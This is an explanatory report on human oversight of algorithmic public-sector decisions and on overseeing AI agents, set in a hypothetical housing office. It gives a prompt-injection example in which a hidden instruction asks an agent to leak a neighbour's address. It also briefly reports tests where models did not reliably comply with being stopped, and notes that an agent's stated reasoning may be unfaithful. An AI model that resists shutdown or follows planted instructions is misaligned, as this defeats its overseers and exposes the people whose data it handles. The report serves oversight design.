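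The city stopped the project mainly because it had compared the model with the caseworkers it was meant to help and found no benefit to offset its bias. The person who received the results had the authority to stop the project. Stopping was also easy, because caseworkers were still doing the job and no service depended on the model. The childcare scandal had probably made it very clear how politically damaging another biased system would be. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start, but the city went ahead with the pilot.

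Dropping the model did not make the old process fair, since caseworkers can be biased too. The pilot also exposed real applicants to a biased system for a few months, though a full launch would have exposed far more people.

In a second example, from Poland, the person affected can override the system. Since 2013, doctors and hospitals have used an automated system to check whether patients have public health insurance. Wrong and outdated records led to thousands of mistakes. In response, the government let patients see the doctor anyway if they sign a statement that the result is wrong and bring proof, such as a payslip, within two weeks. GISWatch reports that this works well in most cases.

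The arrangement works well because patients usually know whether they are insured, and a mistaken visit costs the health service little. It works less well for migrants and homeless people who lack an identity number or documents. In 2018 the press reported that a Romani woman had been refused care for her sick daughter after an error in the system. The right to override the computer did not protect her, and according to GISWatch, prejudice among the medical staff also contributed to the refusal.

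### Who stopped each system?

| System | Who could overrule a result | How often they did | Who stopped or changed the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit model | Reviewing officials | Unknown | Parents, journalists and MPs, then official inquiries |
| VioGén (Spain) | Police; judges could order protection regardless | About 5% | Still in use; the ministry revised it in 2025 |
| Job centre profiling (Poland) | Clerks | Under 4% | Campaigners, the Human Rights Commissioner and a court |
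| Exam grading (England) | Nobody before the results | Never | Protesting pupils, then the government |
| Welfare fraud model (Amsterdam) | Caseworkers, who investigated the flagged files | Not comparable | City management |

The assigned overseers did not stop any of these systems, partly because nobody gave them the power to. A police officer, for example, can change one woman's rating, but only the ministry can change the questionnaire. It would therefore be unfair to blame only front-line staff. Overseers often know where a system goes wrong, but the agencies made little use of that knowledge. Poland might have dropped its profiles four years earlier if it had asked its clerks in 2015 whether they were useful.

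Mistakes seem to be corrected much faster when people can easily see what has happened to them. English pupils all got their results on the same morning and could ask what grade their teachers had given them. Dutch parents received separate letters, and many must have thought they were the only ones. Unemployed Poles could not see how the formula scored their answers. People are more likely to find an agency's mistakes if it tells them the system's result and publishes figures covering everyone.

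### Does a human reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required staff to keep discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". In Green's view, people mostly cannot do what these policies require, such as spotting a system's errors and correcting its biases, but the promise that they will makes it easier for governments to adopt systems that would otherwise be too unreliable or controversial to use.

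On this view, weak oversight can be worse than none because it can make a process look safer than it is, as the Dutch authority's manual review did. If the authority had proposed to investigate families purely because a computer gave them a high score, somebody might have objected sooner.

Before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Koulu (2020) argued in *Human Control over Automation* that EU policy papers ignored decades of research on the limits of human control. Koulu also argued that once human oversight becomes part of the law's procedures, it is harder to ask whether it works at all.

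Green proposes instead to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would also have to provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm effectively. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after a democratic body approved it.

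This would have been a serious obstacle for the Polish system. The ministry would have had to explain publicly why it wanted fixed shares of people in each profile when the law referred to individual needs, and to show that clerks could correct the results. The AI Act's impact assessment covers some of the same questions, but a public body can proceed without anyone's approval.

Amsterdam's experience is mixed evidence for Green's proposal. The city did much of what it recommends, and the model looked fair in tests before the pilot. An agency relying on those tests would have approved it. Justification in advance therefore needs to be combined with monitoring, and approval needs to expire on a set date unless the agency shows results from real use.

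A two-year approval process would also have delayed any benefit from VioGén, which may well have prevented attacks. A reasonable compromise might be to allow small, time-limited trials but require approval before general use.

### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes another danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if the operator had little real control. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

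The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 fits this pattern. Accident investigators criticised the company's design, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They instead charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault for watching a show, but Uber was also at fault for leaving one person to watch a car that mostly drove itself.

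The public cases fit less well. In the Netherlands the cabinet resigned and the state is paying compensation. The Spanish court ruled against the state, not the officer who had filled in the questionnaire. In England the head of Ofqual resigned, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm". The usual reason is probably that people harmed by a wrong official decision normally sue the authority. Public anger also tends to focus on ministers, who are better known than case handlers.

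Individual staff can still carry much of the blame inside an organisation. The Spanish researcher Ujué Agudo told The Star's investigation that people credit the system when it succeeds but, when it fails, "it's a human error". In the same investigation, Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote an EU report on police work against domestic violence, made the opposite complaint, that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for judging what a victim needs. Both can be true, because an officer may feel little responsibility when accepting a rating and then be held responsible for it after a death.

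Koulu notes that legal scholars sometimes defend human control because liability law needs a person to hold responsible. This is a poor reason to appoint an overseer, because if the role exists mainly to provide someone to blame, the organisation has no incentive to give that person enough time or information. A fairer rule would hold the overseer responsible for careless work and the agency responsible for anything the overseer could not reasonably have noticed or changed. For example, an agency that gives a handler 63 seconds per file would be responsible for what the handler misses in that time.

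### What Green's critics can say

The best reply to Green is that people still need a hearing, because even an approved system will make mistakes. The Polish health insurance check and Luz's lawyer helped people whom a better approval process probably would not have. An agency could adopt Green's proposal and still offer such help.

Defenders of the AI Act can add that it regulates the provider's design and data as well as relying on individual overseers. Andrews points out in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that deployers must also give overseers training, authority and support. The article also quotes the researcher Johannes Walter's warning that too many people see oversight as a "panacea". Some of the Act's duties closely match the failures. For example, a provider must enable overseers to interpret an output correctly, which a Dutch official who saw a high score without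 any reasons could not do.

The cases mostly predate the Act's duties, so they can't show whether those duties will work, but two gaps are already visible. First, the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a formula like the Polish one would probably fall outside it. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions do cover such formulas, but only if the decision is solely automated or, since the SCHUFA ruling, draws strongly on a score. Second, systems that public bodies already use need not comply with the Act until August 2030, unless their design changes significantly first.

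VioGén could become the best test of the Act's oversight duties. Sanz Gallardo treats it as high-risk under the Act, and the police will probably still be using some version of it when the duties apply. If officers then have more time, better information and a clear right to disagree, researchers could study whether officers overrule more of the ratings that turn out to be wrong.

### The corrections nobody reports

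Oversight failures are much more likely to become public than successes. Failures can lead to inquiries, but when a case handler phones an employer and rejects a wrong recommendation, the only record may be one line in a log. These cases therefore cannot show how often oversight fails across all public systems, or even whether it fails more often than it works.

The Spanish figures indicate how much evidence could be missing. VioGén has produced nearly three million assessments, according to Sanz Gallardo. If officers changed 5% of them, that is about 150,000 changes. Some may have saved lives, and others may have taken protection away from women who needed it. The known killings are evidence about ratings that turned out badly, but not about most of these changes. The ministry could publish how many ratings officers raised or lowered, and how many women in each group reported another attack.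 Those figures would still need careful interpretation, because a woman whose rating goes up also gets more protection.

The cases also provide little evidence of what would have happened without the software. Before VioGén, Spanish police relied on each officer's experience, and nobody knows how many of the 247 women an officer without the software would have recognised as being in danger. Amsterdam is the exception, because it compared its model with its caseworkers before deciding whether to keep the model.

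## Can the same duties work for AI agents?

The five duties still make sense for AI agents, but people cannot carry them out by approving every action. In a 2026 experiment, people who reviewed a coding agent's commands one at a time approved most of the dangerous ones. Oversight works better when people limit what an agent can access, approve only actions that are serious or hard to undo, and can halt the agent midway. So far, policymakers have mostly applied existing rules to agents.

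### What makes an agent different

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using software tools and needing little prompting, though there is no agreed definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how freely it can choose the steps). For example, an agent that can only read public documents can do little damage even if it is highly autonomous.

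The benefits software in earlier examples produces one recommendation, which one case handler checks. Suppose instead that a public housing office uses an agent to handle its correspondence and tenants' files. The office receives 200 messages a day about repairs, late rent and housing applications. For each message, the agent takes about 15 actions, such as finding the file, updating it, booking a contractor and sending a reply. If a person spent ten seconds approving each of these 3,000 daily actions, the work would take more than eight hours.

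Errors also accumulate. If each action is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 14% of the messages, or 28 a day, will involve at least one error. An early mistake can cause later ones. For example, if the agent opens the file of another tenant with the same surname, it may cancel that tenant's repair and send them a letter containing the first tenant's private details. A reviewer who sees only the letter may find nothing wrong.

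Some of these effects occur outside the office's own systems, for example in the contractor's booking software, where the office cannot restore an old version itself. The agent's speed makes this worse. If a supervisor takes half an hour to notice a problem, an agent that clears the overnight messages in 20 minutes will already have finished.

Agents can also cause a failure together when none of them has malfunctioned. IMDA gives the example of a customer service agent that offers refunds to settle complaints while a second agent blocks large refunds to protect revenue. In the housing office, one agent could promise a tenant compensation for a broken boiler and another could refuse it. Someone therefore has to oversee the whole process as well as each agent.

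### The five duties in a housing office

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The company's agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%. The housing office could sort its agent's actions similarly.

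| Action | Check beforehand | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open the file of the tenant who wrote | None | Someone's private data may be exposed |
| File a letter or move a repair appointment | None; staff check a sample later | Staff restore the old version or rebook |
| Send a standard acknowledgement | None; staff wrote the text | Staff cannot recall it, but it does little harm |
| Write to a tenant about rent arrears | A person approves | Staff cannot recall the letter |
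| Change someone's place on the waiting list | A person approves | Staff can correct it until someone else gets the home |
| Refuse an application, start an eviction or delete a file | The agent has no access | Staff handle these themselves |

Validation then becomes manageable. If 60 of the 200 daily replies concern money or someone's home, and checking each one takes two minutes, a person needs two hours a day. The approval request should show the tenant's original message beside the draft, because a summary by the agent could repeat mistakes in the draft. IMDA suggests refusing an action by default when no approver is available. This works for a letter about arrears but not for a burst pipe at night, so the office should authorise emergency repairs in advance.

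For monitoring, the log should record which agent acted and on whose behalf, the message that prompted it, the files it opened, each change it made, and who approved it. Since nobody will read 3,000 entries a day, the office can set alerts for events such as the agent opening the file of a tenant who hasn't written, and have staff follow a sample of messages from beginning to end. The agent must not be able to delete entries. Its written reasoning can help staff find an error, but IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

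Intervention depends on what staff can undo. If the system keeps earlier versions of each file, staff can reverse a wrong entry in seconds. They also need a list of everything that followed from the entry, because correcting the file doesn't rebook a repair that was cancelled because of it. A tenant who reports a mistake should reach a person with the authority to correct both the entry and its consequences.

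Restriction matters most and, as with the benefits software, the limits should be enforced outside the agent. IMDA prefers access controls to written instructions, which an agent may bypass or "forget". Access limits also protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a message or document. For example, a tenant could attach a letter with a hidden instruction to send back a neighbour's new address. If the agent can open only the sender's own file, it cannot see that address.

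Limits on access do not solve every privacy problem. Google and Singapore's government tested agents that operate a computer as a person would, including on applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, IMDA reports, the agent included personal details that the application did not need. The agent had permission to see those details, so an access control would not have helped. An office using such an agent would need a form with fixed fields, or a person to check applications before the agent submits them.

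An agent is harder to shut down during a task than between tasks. It may, for example, have booked a contractor but not yet told the tenant. To stop it safely, the office cancels its access to every system, holds unsent letters and lists unfinished messages for staff to complete. Someone then calls the contractor about the booking. In tests, some models have not reliably complied with being stopped, so the office should cut off the agent's access from outside as well as telling it to stop.

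### How often people approve and interrupt agents

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and mostly concern its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

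| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, usually less than a minute. Anthropic interprets the figures as showing that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene. This is plausible, but not every interruption prevents harm. In 32% of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway.

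Across a wider range of agents built on Anthropic's models, 73% of actions seemed to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes misclassified actions without human involvement as having it. The 0.8% is probably too low for a housing office, since nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. If the office's agent sends one reply to each message, about 7% of its actions are replies that nobody can take back.

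Later data show that many approvals receive little attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to take a single action. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

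The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The fall over the session suggests that frequent requests make each approval less useful, and is a strong argument against asking housing staff to approve 3,000 actions a day.

People are more critical of plans, and users reject 39% of those Claude Code presents before starting work. Some rejections will reflect taste rather than errors, but a plan at least lets a person see how the steps fit together. For a complicated case, such as merging two tenants' files, the housing office could have a member of staff approve the plan first and then the final letter.

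### When one AI system checks another

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these approvals with an automated check, called auto mode, as the default for many Claude Code users. A separate AI classifier examines each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's systems. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

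The classifier blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have raised the total only to 943. The testers were answering a stream of routine requests, so this result may not apply to all human review. Someone who checks one important letter might do much better.

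Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since its business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes.

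Independent developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests do not keep people safe. But Willison points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more outside confirmation that it protects against hidden instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found that an earlier version of the classifier missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

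People disagree about whether this arrangement is still human oversight. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that a legal duty to approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. On this view, people remain in charge because they set the rules, receive the difficult cases and can stop the agent. IMDA also accepts agents that monitor other agents, but as an addition to human oversight, with some human review in proportion to the risk.

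The main objection is that when only a classifier examines an action, no person has judged it. A classifier can catch errors, but it cannot answer for a decision in court or give a tenant a genuine hearing. Two AI systems may also share a weakness, especially if the same company built both. A document that misleads the agent may also mislead the monitor.

The classifier is therefore better described as an automatic restriction that also helps people monitor the agent, and calling it "human oversight" would be misleading. The housing office would still need an assigned overseer who sees what the classifier blocks, checks some of what it allows, and can change its rules or turn the agent off. The overseer should also test the classifier with planted errors, as an agency can test its human reviewers. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

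### How policy has responded

The EU has no separate law for AI agents, but the AI Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them, according to the European Commission's FAQ *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* Transparency rules already apply to agents that interact with people, and high-risk agents will have to meet the oversight requirements once those take effect. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

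The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address a loophole: a provider could split a high-risk task among several agents and claim that each does something minor. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats linked systems, including agents that coordinate their actions, as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone. If one agent summarises housing applications, a second scores them and a third drafts the refusals, the provider has to assess all three together.

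Many offices will buy a general assistant instead of specialised housing software. Under its draft, the European Commission would treat a product marketed for almost any purpose as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. This would stop a provider from advertising an agent for "all your casework" and then blaming the housing office for using it to decide applications.

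Legal researchers doubt that these adjustments are enough. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note that the AI Act predates the widespread use of agents and faces significant obstacles in governing them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares eleven legal and policy texts, including the Act and the OECD's AI Recommendation, and concludes that they fail to fit agents for structural reasons. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes during use in ways nobody can trace.

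The same paper proposes that providers begin by listing an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. For the housing agent, the list would include the contractor's booking system and neighbours whom tenants mention in complaints. Such a list is useful even without a new law, because the office cannot limit or halt a connection it does not know about.

The OECD's work is at an earlier stage. Its working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) compares existing definitions of agents and relates them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. A shared vocabulary is useful, but a housing office can't use it to decide which letters a person should approve. Singapore's framework is far more practical, and IMDA revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies. However, it is guidance, and many of its examples are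 companies' accounts of their own systems.

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisory group published a joint statement. The Commission's news page called this an unusual step, according to Humana (2026) in *When advisers say AI must protect human agency*. The advisers argue in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. They would let lower-risk uses advance faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them.

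The AI Act classifies most high-risk systems by their purpose, so an agent that only answers tenants' letters might fall outside its oversight duties, even if it sends 200 messages a day that nobody can take back. The advisers' criteria, "highly autonomous or difficult to reverse", could cover that agent, but their statement is advice that the Commission does not have to follow.
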